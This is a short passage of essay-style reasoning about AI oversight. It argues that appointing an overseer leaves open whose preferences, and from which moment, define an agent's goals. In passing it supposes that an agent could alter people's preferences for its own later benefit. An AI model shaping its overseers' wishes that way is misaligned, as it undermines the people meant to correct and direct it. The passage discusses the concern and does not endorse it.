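Appointing a separate overseer wouldn't avoid the choice. If the overseer tries to approve whatever the developers want, he has to decide which month's wishes count. If he relies on his own values, he needs some authority to put them above the developers' wishes, and his values may change too.

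Letting people decide can still be an improvement, because they can discuss which of their preferences they endorse, and the agent has less reason to change those preferences for its own later benefit. But before the overseer's approval can guide the agent towards a project, the overseer has to decide whose preferences, and from which time, should determine the project's value.
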